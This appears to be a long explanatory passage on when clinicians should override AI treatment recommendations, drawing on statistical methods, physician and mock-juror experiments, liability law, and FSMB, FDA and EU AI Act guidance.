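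### Facts the model has already counted

Suppose a model doubles its estimate of a patient's risk of a major bleed from 3% to 6% because she is over 80. A doctor who doubles the figure again because old people bleed more easily will wrongly arrive at 12%, since the 6% already accounts for her age.

Clinicians can catch many errors by checking a model's list of inputs, but a model can also receive a fact and then discard most of it. The AI Clinician, for example, gives the same advice to every patient in a group, even if they differ in a recorded detail that matters. Such a difference is a reason to override the advice only if the doctor knows how the model handles that detail.

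A general feeling of doubt is harder to assess. Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026) point out in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* that doctors often respond to visual or auditory cues from patients that are difficult to record in a dataset. A doctor's unease may come from a cue like this, for example the colour of the patient's skin, or from a bad experience with a different patient last week. The doctor can try to find out which by examining the patient again or ordering a test. If that turns up nothing specific, the feeling deserves weight only if similar feelings have led doctors to better choices in the past.

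### Do doctors' choices contain useful information?

Shahn and Stensrud show how to test this for doctors as a group, by combining a trial with records of usual care. They score each patient's outcome from 0 to 1, with higher scores being better, and use four quantities:

- V_T is the mean outcome if everyone gets the treatment.
- V_C is the mean outcome if no one does.
- V_U is the mean outcome under usual care, when doctors decide.
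- p is the share of patients whom doctors treat under usual care.

The gain score is then

G = V_U − (pV_T + (1 − p)V_C)

The part in brackets is the mean outcome if a lottery picked the same share of patients for treatment. If doctors chose by something irrelevant, such as hair colour, they would do no better than the lottery and G would be zero. A positive G means that doctors tend to treat the patients who benefit more, whether or not they know how they do it.

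Suppose 50% of patients recover if no one is treated, 60% recover if everyone is treated, and 58% recover under usual care, in which doctors treat half the patients. The lottery would give a recovery rate of 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.55, so G is 0.58 − 0.55 = 0.03. The doctors are using real information, but two more patients in every hundred would recover if they treated everyone.

The same four numbers show where the doctors go wrong. Usual care differs from treating no one only in the patients whom doctors treat, and from treating everyone only in those they leave untreated. This gives the average effect in each group:

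| Patients | Calculation | Extra recoveries per 100 if treated |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors treat them (half) | (0.58 − 0.50) / 0.5 | 16 |
| Doctors leave them untreated (half) | (0.60 − 0.58) / 0.5 | 4 |

The doctors correctly identify the patients who benefit most, but they withhold the treatment from others who would also benefit. Their judgement would help decide who should get it first if the treatment were scarce, but it isn't a good reason to leave anyone untreated.

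If 63% had recovered under usual care, treating the untreated patients would have led to 6 fewer recoveries per hundred of them, and usual care would have had a higher recovery rate than either arm of the trial. Shahn and Stensrud cite a textbook example of this in lung cancer patients. In that situation, patients do better on average by following their doctor than by following the trial, though some may still have reason to think that people like them receive poor care.

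G can be negative even if some doctors choose well, because other doctors' mistakes can outweigh their skill. A small positive G may reflect only differences between the patients. If the patients in the usual-care records were slightly healthier than those in the trial, and 3 more in every hundred would have recovered anyway, G would be 0.03 even if the doctors had no useful information. Analysts therefore have to adjust for such differences before crediting the doctors.

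### How many doctors could beat the trial's better treatment?

A doctor might accept that most colleagues would do better to treat everyone, but claim to be an exception. Shahn and Stensrud calculate how common such exceptions could be when usual care does better than treating no one but worse than treating everyone. The share of encounters in which the doctor's own strategy matches or beats treating everyone is at most

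(V_U − V_C) / (V_T − V_C)

Suppose that, compared with treating no one, treating everyone adds 0.25 to the mean outcome and usual care adds 0.05. If no doctor does worse than treating no one, at most 0.05/0.25, or 20%, of encounters can be with doctors who add at least 0.25. A larger share would raise the gain from usual care above 0.05.

The calculation assumes that no doctor does that badly. It also assumes that how doctors choose treatments is unrelated to the kinds of patient they see. This would be false if, for example, patients who benefit more from treatment tended to go to academic hospitals, where doctors treated more aggressively. Finally, it assumes that the trial results apply to the patients in the usual-care records.

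The 20% is an upper limit, and the true share could be zero if all the doctors were about equally good. In the earlier example, with recovery rates of 50%, 60% and 58%, the limit is 80%, so a patient learns very little from it. A small average effect also allows for a larger share of good doctors. In another of Shahn and Stensrud's examples, the treatment adds only 0.05 and usual care adds 0.03, so the limit is 60%.

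The limit is lower for doctors who beat the trial's better treatment by a useful margin. With gains of 0.25 and 0.05, doctors who beat treating everyone by 0.05 or more can account for at most 17% of encounters. If doctors treat 79% of patients, this maximum falls to 10%.

A patient may believe that their doctor is one of the good ones, perhaps because the doctor has an excellent reputation. Suppose one encounter in six is with a doctor who beats treating everyone by 0.05. The other doctors must then do no better than treating no one, which is 0.25 worse than treating everyone. Because the loss from a bad doctor is five times the gain from a good one, trusting the doctor over the trial makes sense only if the patient is more than 83% sure that the doctor is good. A medical degree from a famous university is unlikely to justify raising that probability from 17% to over 83%.

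The limit applies to encounters between patients and doctors. If good doctors see more patients than other doctors do, their share of all doctors will be smaller than their share of encounters. A hospital that knew which doctor treated each patient, and had many comparable patients for each doctor, could estimate each doctor's results directly.

Shahn and Stensrud's method also counts every decision equally, although doctors are surer of some than of others. Once a trial has shown that a treatment works, many doctors will start giving it to almost everyone and withhold it only when they feel strongly that they should. Those rare exceptions may be better judged than the decisions in older records. The method also covers only a single choice of treatment, so it misses skill in knowing when to wait.

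More importantly for overrides, it compares doctors with a fixed treatment, not with an AI. A doctor's choices might be better than giving everyone that treatment but still worse than those of a model that selects patients well. To judge the doctor's overrides, researchers have to look at the patients on whom the doctor and the model disagree.

### Rules that use the doctor's intention

*Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet, 2024) proposes treating the doctor's intended choice as another characteristic of the patient. In Mueller and Pearl's example, Dawid and Senn used the men's preferred treatment in much the same way. The doctor's intention can stand in for whatever the doctor has noticed but nobody has recorded.

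Take the model that predicted an increase of 4 deaths per hundred from a drug. Suppose researchers run a trial in patients for whom it advises against the drug. They ask each doctor for a decision before assigning the treatment at random, and the doctors would give the drug to a quarter of the patients anyway. Either of these results would agree perfectly with the model's prediction:

| Doctor's intention | Share of patients | Change in deaths per 100, first possibility | Change in deaths per 100, second possibility |
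|---|---|---|---|
| Give the drug | 25% | −5 | +1 |
| Withhold the drug | 75% | +7 | +5 |
| All patients | 100% | +4 | +4 |

In the first case, the hospital should let doctors override the model, because the drug saves 5 of every 100 patients for whom they want to use it. In the second, the doctors can tell that the drug is less dangerous for some patients, but every 100 overrides still cause one extra death. The doctors' choices are informative in both cases, but whether they justify an override depends on the drug's effect among the patients for whom the doctors would override.

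If researchers know the treatment effects accurately, the best rule that uses both a patient's recorded characteristics and the doctor's intention does at least as well on average as the doctors themselves or the best rule that uses only the recorded characteristics. Adding the doctor's intention makes no difference if the record already contains everything relevant that doctors act on. In some groups, the best rule may do the opposite of what doctors intend, as it does for the women in Mueller and Pearl's example who would have avoided the drug, so using a doctor's opinion doesn't mean giving the doctor the final decision.

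Laurendeau and colleagues extend the idea to treatments that doctors adjust over time. They show that doctors can outperform even the best rule learned from a large, perfectly run trial if they use information the trial did not record. But asking doctors what they intend to do at every step is difficult. If the algorithm keeps ignoring a doctor's choices, the doctor has little reason to think carefully about the next one and may not report it reliably.

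Under one proposed type of rule, called an initiation regime, the doctor treats the patient freely at first, then hands over to an algorithm when that becomes more beneficial. When this happens depends on the patient's history, including the doctor's choices so far. Some patients might switch immediately and others never.

Laurendeau and colleagues illustrate the data needed with a trial of treatments for chronic low back pain in 630 patients. The trial assigned patients to the drug duloxetine or to enhanced self-care, and three months later to either exercise and manual therapy or a psychological therapy. It did not record what the doctors would have recommended, so Laurendeau and colleagues consider adding records of 1,000 hypothetical patients whose doctors chose freely. They prove mathematically that the combined rule does best, but a hospital working from limited data could still misjudge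 when to switch.

*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) gives a simpler approach for decisions about hospital admission. It groups patients whom an algorithm cannot distinguish, then either makes the same decision for the whole group or leaves each decision to the doctor. One policy admits every patient with a predicted risk of an adverse event of at least 90% and leaves the others to doctors. Another automates decisions for every group except the one in which doctors' judgement adds the most. A hospital could use this approach to allow overrides only for the kinds of patient where they help.

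### Can doctors learn from patients that an AI is wrong?

A doctor may want to override a model because its advice hasn't matched the results in previous patients. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians notice such a mismatch. Across two experiments, 223 physicians each treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other 30 as having low sensitivity. The physicians chose whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

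The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups. In the first experiment it raised the recovery rate from 20% to 70%, and in the second it did nothing. Afterwards, the physicians rated its effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues took the correct rating to be the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
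|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Gave drug to "high sensitivity" patients | 89% | 78% |
| Gave drug to "low sensitivity" patients | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' ratings of the drug were almost exactly right on average for the "low sensitivity" patients and too high for the "high sensitivity" patients. They still gave the drug to fewer of the "low sensitivity" patients, though it would have helped them. These treatment decisions may have made the labels look accurate. At the average rates of treatment, about 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the "low sensitivity" patients, only because more of them received the drug.

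The physicians also had few untreated patients for comparison in the "high sensitivity" group, only about three on average. There is a roughly even chance that none of three untreated patients would recover, which would make the drug appear to raise recovery from zero to 70%. This could explain some of the overrating even if the physicians placed no special trust in AI.

It can't explain the second experiment so easily. On average, the physicians left about 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated, and about 13 of those would have recovered. They treated about 11, of whom about 8 would have recovered. They had good evidence that the drug made no difference in this group, but still gave it an average rating of 47. Perhaps some were rating how often patients recovered with the drug and ignoring how often they recovered without it.

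In both experiments, physicians who gave the drug to more "low sensitivity" patients also tended to rate it more highly in that group. In the first, neither their attitude to AI nor their view of this AI's reliability significantly affected how often they gave the drug. Vinas and colleagues had found a similar pattern in the general public, so medical training did not appear to protect against it.

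The experiments differ from real practice in ways that matter for overrides. The physicians knew nothing about each patient except the AI's label, so they could not notice a fact the model lacked, such as a broken leg. They had no reason to think the AI was experimental, and they saw its label before deciding. Vinas and colleagues recruited them online and took their word that they were doctors. The results are good evidence against trusting a doctor's impression of a model's accuracy after a few dozen patients, but they don't test what doctors do when they know something specific that the model doesn't take into account.

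### How AI advice changes prescriptions

Two earlier studies used more realistic cases, with advice from versions of the AI Clinician. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of fluid and a vasopressor for real patients with sepsis. For some patients the doctors saw only the clinical data. For others they also saw the doses other doctors had given, the AI's recommended doses, or the AI's doses with the five patient characteristics that best explained them.

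On average, the doses doctors chose with the AI's recommendation differed from those chosen without it by 90 ml of fluid per hour and 0.05 µg/kg/min of vasopressor. When the recommendation came with an explanation, the differences were 85 ml and 0.05. All four differences were statistically significant. Seeing other doctors' doses produced smaller differences of 70 ml and 0.04, which were not significant. These figures ignore direction, and some difference would arise by chance, so they don't show how far doctors moved towards the AI's dose.

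The explanations did not make doctors follow the AI more closely, and the doctors who called them useful were no more likely to follow it than the others. Some doctors said the characteristics shown made no physiological sense. That could be a reason for doubt, but Nagendran and colleagues point out that an AI may also find real patterns that doctors don't recognise.

Nobody knew the best doses for these patients, so the study can't show whether the advice improved treatment. Nagendran and colleagues cite other experiments in which the researchers knew the advice was wrong. In one, only 10% of 50 general practitioners rejected an AI's mistaken advice about a skin problem. In a study of X-rays, specialists were considerably better than other doctors at rejecting bad advice, though they still made mistakes. In a study of antidepressants, explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately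 poor recommendations.

The other study found much more resistance. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients with sepsis, the first without the AI. The researchers chose cases in which the AI's advice differed from what most doctors had done. The clinicians chose the same treatment as the AI 42% of the time when they saw its advice, compared with 33% when they didn't.

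Seven of the clinicians ignored the AI in every case. Twelve adapted its recommendations, for example by accepting its advice on fluids but not on the vasopressor, or by giving fluids first and waiting to see whether the patient still needed the vasopressor. Three either accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, and two always accepted at least part of each recommendation.

Negotiating can be sensible if the doctor has a good reason to change one part of the AI's recommendation. But an AI's estimate for a combination of treatments may not apply when a doctor gives only half of it. The clinicians agreed with the senior doctors' usual choice 50% of the time when they saw the AI's advice, compared with 63% when they didn't. They fully followed the AI in only 6 of the 36 decisions that departed from that choice. The advice may therefore have led some of them to treatments that neither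 the AI nor most senior doctors would have chosen.

The clinicians' reasons for rejecting the advice varied in quality. One chose fluids because the patient was young, had no heart problems and had lost a lot of fluid, all of which was in the data. Some rejected a recommendation mainly because it differed from their usual practice. Others objected to a dose of 75 ml of fluid over four hours, which they thought was far too small to make a difference. The low doses came from the way the model's developers had divided past doses into five levels, so the objection was a good reason to reject the dose but not necessarily the advice to give fluid.

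Eleven clinicians said they would want more information from the bedside. Several mentioned a leg raise, in which a doctor lifts the patient's legs to return more blood to the heart. If the heart then pumps more blood, the patient is likely to respond well to fluids. The result of a leg raise comes close to Meehl's example, because it is a new fact about the patient that bears directly on the effect of the treatment. However, the clinicians had only the recorded data and a generic description of each patient, so Sivaraman and colleagues could not test whether such facts lead to better overrides.

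### Reasons that doctors find after disagreeing

A doctor who disagrees with an AI may look for a reason only afterwards. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied how different kinds of AI information affect this process. They observed six intensive care teams at work, then asked 25 physicians near the end of their training to think aloud about four complex sepsis cases. In three of the cases, each physician saw a different AI display based on similar past patients, such as an estimated risk of death or the treatments other doctors had given.

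Disagreeing with the AI sometimes led to a more specific diagnosis. An AI display suggested that one patient would do best without fluids or vasopressors. A physician who disagreed asked why the patient might need a vasopressor, and concluded that liver disease was probably causing her kidneys to fail. This gave the physician a reason another doctor could check. But the physician found it while defending an existing opinion, and people can usually find some support for what they already believe. A doctor could guard against this by asking what finding would show that the AI was right, then looking for it.

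The displays also influenced physicians even when they gave no reason for a treatment. One case involved a patient who might have had too much fluid. Of the 19 physicians who saw a mention of diuretics, 12 considered giving them and 9 did, while only 1 of the 6 who saw no AI display considered them. In four cases, physicians abandoned a plan after seeing that few other doctors had chosen it. This may have prevented an uncommon mistake or discouraged a good decision for an unusual patient.

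One type of display, which highlighted how a patient differed from similar past patients, was more useful for finding missing facts. In one case, it highlighted a history of heart valve disease. Four of the five physicians who saw this took extra time to look for other signs of heart trouble. They decided that the valve problem had resolved and that the patient could tolerate more fluid. None of the six physicians without an AI display gave her more than a litre.

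The study did not measure whether any of these changes improved treatment. It does suggest that when the doctor and the model disagree, it is better to find out what is unusual about the patient before deciding which is right.

### Which overrides the evidence supports

No experiment described here gave doctors a decisive fact that the AI lacked and then measured whether they used it well. The case for overriding on such a fact rests on Meehl's argument and the statistical results of Stensrud and colleagues. The case is strongest when another clinician can verify the fact, the model did not use it, and there is good evidence that it changes the treatment's effect. A severe allergy, a false laboratory result or a poor response to a leg raise could all meet these conditions.

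A doctor can also justifiably reject a recommendation because of a known fault in the model, such as dose levels that bear little relation to practice. But the fault may affect only part of the advice. If the model recommends an implausibly small amount of fluid, the doctor should still consider whether the patient needs fluid.

The evidence makes it doubtful that doctors should override a model because of the results they remember from previous patients. The doctors studied by Vinas and colleagues drew the wrong conclusions even when they saw every outcome immediately. In practice, doctors see outcomes late or not at all, and their patients differ in many ways besides their treatment. Detecting a fall in the death rate from 20% to 15% takes about 900 patients in each arm of a trial, which is far more overrides of one kind than any doctor is likely to make. A hospital could learn more by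 recording what doctors intend to do and why before they see the model's advice, then running trials where it is unclear which choice is better.

The same failure to learn is a reason not to follow a model just because it has seemed reliable. Physicians in those experiments trusted a useless classification and withheld an effective drug from patients who needed it. Accepting a recommendation because of a vague feeling is no better supported than overriding it for that reason, which may also be wrong.

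If a doctor feels uneasy about a recommendation but can't say why, the best response is usually to look for the missing fact. For a septic patient, that might mean doing a leg raise or a heart ultrasound before giving more fluid. If the patient can't wait and the examination finds nothing new, the unease is a weak reason to depart from a model that has performed well in similar patients. It may be enough to decide the choice if nobody has tested the model in such patients and the treatments otherwise seem equally good.

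## When a departure from trial evidence or from the AI is reasonable

A decision is correct if it gives the patient the treatment that is in fact better, and reasonable if it was sensible given what the doctor knew at the time or could easily have found out. A patient can die after a doctor overrides a model for a good reason, or recover after a doctor follows one carelessly.

### Four decisions about one drug

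Take the invented trial in which a drug cut deaths from 20% to 15%, and the model that predicts 4 extra deaths per hundred patients like this one. Doctors normally prescribe the drug, so the model's advice to withhold it is unusual. Four doctors receive this advice:

- The first accepts it because researchers have tested the model successfully in two other trials. The patient lives. The decision was reasonable, though the patient would probably have lived with the drug too.
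- The second accepts it for the same reason, and the patient dies. This decision was just as reasonable, because the doctor knew exactly what the first one knew.
- The third prescribes the drug without reading the model's warning. The patient lives, but the decision was careless.
- The fourth reads the warning, finds that the model used another patient's kidney results, and prescribes the drug. The patient dies. The decision was still reasonable.

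A single outcome is also weak evidence of whether the model was right. Suppose a doctor thinks it equally likely that the model's figures or the trial's figures apply to patients like this one. If the model is right, 24% of these patients die on the drug, compared with 15% if the trial is right. If the doctor prescribes the drug and the patient dies, the probability that the model was right rises only from 50% to 62%. If the patient lives, it falls to 47%.

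### What the standard of care protects

Courts judge negligence against the standard of care, which is the conduct expected of a reasonably competent clinician in the circumstances. In both the United States and Germany, a patient who sues must generally show that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused an injury. A negligence claim against a doctor who was careless but caused no injury would therefore generally fail.

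*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) examines how American law would treat doctors who follow or reject AI advice. It considers eight scenarios, which vary by whether the AI recommends standard or nonstandard care, whether its advice is correct, and whether the doctor follows it. Doctors risk liability only when the AI correctly recommends standard care and they reject the advice, or when it incorrectly recommends nonstandard care and they follow it. In both scenarios, the patient receives nonstandard care and is injured.

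On this analysis, the second doctor is in more legal danger than the fourth, although both acted reasonably. The second withheld a drug that doctors normally prescribe, while the fourth gave it. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes Price and colleagues' conclusion that the "safest" use of medical AI is as a "confirmatory tool" for decisions doctors would make anyway. They recognised that a doctor who uses AI only for confirmation gains little from it.

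The standard of care allows some variation in practice. American courts often accept a practice that only a respectable minority of doctors follow. Some courts also now ask what a reasonable doctor would do rather than what doctors customarily do, which makes it easier for the second doctor to defend the decision using the model's test results. According to HealthExec, Price and colleagues expected courts to accept reliance on AI as a defence long before holding doctors liable for rejecting it.

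The patient's family would also have to show that withholding the drug caused the death, and American civil courts usually ask whether this is more likely than not. A court can't determine that from the trial's figures. Of every 20 patients who die without the drug, it would have saved at least 5, but it might have saved all 20 if it also kills other patients. The probability that the drug would have saved this patient is therefore between 25% and 100%.

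### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Few real cases have tested these predictions, so researchers have asked potential jurors about invented ones. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an online experiment conducted in March 2020 with a representative sample of American adults. The researchers excluded 704 of the 2,060 people who finished it, nearly all for failing comprehension checks, but including them did not change the findings.

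Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system with all the necessary approvals. The AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

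In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The doctors' ratings matter because German courts decide malpractice cases without lay juries and rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table gives each group's average ratings, where a higher number means that participants judged the decision more reasonable.

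| Participants | Standard dose, as AI advised | Standard dose, against AI advice | Nonstandard dose, as AI advised | Nonstandard dose, against AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, repeat study | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | about 6.1 | 5.31 |

In the 2020 sample, following the AI raised the rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points whether or not the AI had recommended it. Participants seem to have credited the doctor separately for following the AI and for following ordinary practice. The same pattern appears in the American repeat study, but the effects are much smaller, at 0.42 and 0.29 points. Changes in the wording of the question and in how the researchers recruited participants may explain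 part of the drop.

A doctor who receives an unusual recommendation must give up one of these advantages. In 2020, participants rated accepting such advice slightly higher than rejecting it, but none of the three later samples showed a significant difference. Tacconelli and colleagues call the two choices statistically equivalent, but they set the limit for equivalence at half a standard deviation, so a modest difference is still possible. Among German doctors, for example, the 95% interval runs from 0.20 points in favour of rejecting the advice to 0.75 in favour of accepting it.

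These results count against the view that jurors will punish doctors for following an unusual recommendation, but they are weaker evidence about what happens in court. Most malpractice cases settle, and a judge can decide for the doctor without a jury if nobody disputes that the doctor gave standard care. The participants heard no expert witnesses and did not discuss the case with other jurors. They also knew that the hospital had adopted the AI for routine use, so the results may not apply to a doctor who consults a chatbot.

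Experiments with X-rays and brain scans show a larger penalty for disagreeing with AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study of more than 1,300 people who acted as jurors. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI. That share was half when an AI had also missed the bleeding and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

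When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleeding, half of the participants sided with the patient against the radiologist. That fell to a third among participants who were told how often the AI's negative results were wrong. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people otherwise tend to assume AI "gets everything perfect".

Bernstein and other researchers then tested whether the order of work matters. They gave 282 mock jurors a similar case, in which an AI had correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal (Penn State, *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*). Nearly 75% found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. AJMC (2026) points out that nobody knows whether a second reading would also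 protect a radiologist when the AI misses the problem.

The jurors knew the right answer for these scans. But when a doctor chooses a treatment, nobody learns what the other treatment would have done, so it is harder for a lawyer to prove that the AI was right. Doctors still worry about having to justify disagreeing with it. One psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" If this fear leads doctors to accept advice they think is wrong, patients get unnecessary tests or worse treatment.

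### What medical boards and regulators ask

US state medical boards license doctors and can discipline them, but have no direct power over AI tools. Their national body, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB, 2024), has therefore issued guidance on how boards should oversee doctors who use AI. TechTarget quotes the guidance's central principle, that doctors who choose to use AI "accept responsibility for responding appropriately to the AI's recommendations".

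*FSMB Recommendations for the Ethical Integration of AI in Healthcare* says that doctors should be able to give a rationale for following the AI or departing from it, and should record that rationale. Even if the model is opaque, the doctor must offer a reasonable interpretation of its output. This is less than the full explanation that Chan requires. A doctor could probably meet the FSMB requirement by explaining what the model predicts, how well it has performed in similar patients and why its advice suits this patient.

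Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association, objected in 2024 that the FSMB would make doctors solely liable for harm from these tools. Law360 reports that he argued responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to reduce the harm. His argument is good for faults a doctor can't detect, such as an error in the training data, but much weaker when the doctor could have noticed that the model had the wrong kidney results.

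In May 2026, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB, 2026) set up a group to draft recommendations or model guidelines for state boards, with particular emphasis on AI tools that work with little or no supervision by a doctor. Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) urges the FSMB to go further and have boards require records of when clinicians override or reject an AI's output, so that a doctor's oversight is more than nominal. Such records would be useful, but requiring them only for overrides would make it easier to accept bad advice than to reject it. Boards could avoid this by asking clinicians for a short reason whenever the AI's advice departs from standard care, whether they accept or reject it.

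The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software itself. Its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), explains which programs fall outside the legal definition of a medical device. One condition for this exclusion, set by Congress, is that a clinician can "independently review the basis" for a recommendation and so need not rely primarily on it. Software that does not meet this condition may still be legal, but the FDA can regulate it as a device.

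According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers meet the condition by stating what the software is for, which patients it covers and what inputs it needs, and by describing in plain language how they built and tested it. For the drug in the invented trial, a doctor could learn from this that the model's developers used hospital records and had few patients with kidney failure. The doctor might still not learn why the model predicted harm for this patient.

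The 2026 guidance also makes it easier for developers to offer a single recommendation. Previously, software had to provide a list of options to stay outside the device rules. The FDA now says it will not enforce its device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. A doctor who sees one recommendation may have to work harder to remember the alternatives.

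The FDA considers that clinicians may be unable to review the basis of a recommendation when they have to act quickly. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has not said which decisions count as time-critical. Advice on vasopressors for a patient in septic shock would seem to qualify, while advice on statins would not. Distinguishing urgent decisions from others is sensible for clinicians too, because a doctor with a week to decide has little excuse for not finding out where a recommendation came from.

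Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

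The Act lets clinicians reject a recommendation but gives no criteria for when they should. Many may not know about the Act. *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness* reports that only 24.8% were familiar with it in a 2026 survey of 109 clinicians, managers and other staff at one Romanian centre.

### Disagreement as a reason to ask a colleague

In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (2022), the philosophers Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose a simple procedure for doctors who use an AI for second opinions on diagnoses. The doctor can go ahead if the AI's diagnosis matches their own, but should ask another human if it differs. Hospitals would then save their specialists' time for the hard cases, and a person who can give reasons and take responsibility would help to resolve each disagreement.

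The same rule could work for treatment decisions, but a colleague may share the doctor's error. The two may have trained at the same hospital, read the same guidelines and learned to overlook the same side effect. A junior colleague may also hesitate to contradict a senior one.

Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about 100 patients, each with two possible treatments. The doctor is right about 40 and the AI about 60. A colleague who judges independently chooses the better treatment for 80% of patients. The next table compares this colleague with one who repeats the doctor's opinion half the time.

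| | Independent colleague | Colleague who repeats the doctor's view half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who get the better treatment if the colleague decides | 80 | 60 |
| Chance the doctor is right when the colleague agrees with the doctor | 73% | 50% |
| Chance the AI is right when the colleague agrees with the AI | 86% | 86% |

With the second colleague, the procedure does no better than following the AI every time. Agreement between the two doctors is weak evidence because it often comes from shared habits. But when the second colleague sides with the AI, that is as informative as when the first does, because the colleague has then thought independently. A doctor should therefore take it very seriously when a close colleague prefers the AI's recommendation.

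The doctor can make a second opinion more independent by asking someone from another department or hospital, and by presenting the patient's case before revealing either their own recommendation or the AI's. If the dispute is about one fact, such as whether the drug is safe with poor kidney function, a kidney specialist or pharmacist will be more useful than another general physician.

No hospital could follow this procedure for every disagreement, and a patient in shock can't wait for a meeting. The procedure makes the most sense when a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse, and when neither the doctor nor the AI has clearly better evidence.

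### The trade-off inside a recommendation

Even a perfectly accurate model can recommend the wrong treatment for a patient if it is designed for a goal the patient doesn't share. In *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024) imagine Alice, who has advanced cancer and hopes to live until her granddaughter's birth in six months. An opaque algorithm recommends palliative care over chemotherapy because it is designed to maximise quality-adjusted life, which counts time in poor health as worth less than time in good health.

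Suppose Alice can expect four months with palliative care, at 80% of full quality of life, or seven months with chemotherapy, at 40%. Palliative care gives her the equivalent of 3.2 months in full health and chemotherapy 2.8, so the algorithm recommends palliative care. But with palliative care she would probably die before the birth. If she cares more about living until the birth than about comfort, chemotherapy is the better choice.

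Her doctor can't reject the recommendation just because the algorithm was designed for a different goal from Alice's. The algorithm may have predicted that chemotherapy would cause more pain than she could bear, or would not keep her alive for six months either. In both cases she might still choose palliative care. To decide, she needs to know how likely she is to live until the birth with each treatment, and what those months would probably be like.

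Muralidharan and colleagues argue that doctors owe patients this kind of justification because patients have authority over their own bodies, and because the same treatment can benefit one patient and not another with the same illness when their priorities differ. They imagine a doctor who has known a patient for thirty years and tells her that one option is best for her. The doctor is right, and the patient has good reason to believe it. But the doctor has taken over the decision, because the patient can't see how the treatment serves what she cares about.

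Some patients want their doctor to decide, and they can reasonably delegate the choice. That is different from a doctor making the choice without being asked. In an emergency, there may be time for only a sentence of explanation. Neither exception applies when the doctor has time to talk and the patient wants to know.

Developers could ask patients for their preferences and feed them into the model. Muralidharan and colleagues think this would help but would not be enough, because it is hard to program in every event that might matter to someone, such as a birth. They favour models that show how values lead to a recommendation. It would be simpler for the model to predict the results of each treatment separately and for Alice and her doctor to weigh them. The model could then remain opaque, as long as its predictions were reliable.

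### What to tell the patient when model and trial conflict

In the invented case, the doctor should tell the patient that the two sources disagree, because a reasonable person would want to know that a drug might raise the risk of death. The doctor could put it like this:

"In a large trial, 15 out of 100 people died with this drug and 20 without it. A computer model suggests that among 100 people like you, 24 would die with the drug and 20 without it. Researchers have tested the model in only one other group of patients, so I trust the trial more, and I recommend the drug. It often causes nausea. If you would rather not take it, we can watch you closely and decide again on Friday."

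The doctor's explanation to the patient covers the expected results of each option, the model's role, the strength of the evidence, the doctor's own recommendation and the reason for it, the side effects and the alternative. The patient doesn't need to know how the model's software works. The doctor can also leave out a conflict between the model and the trial evidence if it has disappeared, for example because the laboratory corrected a false result and the model now recommends the drug.

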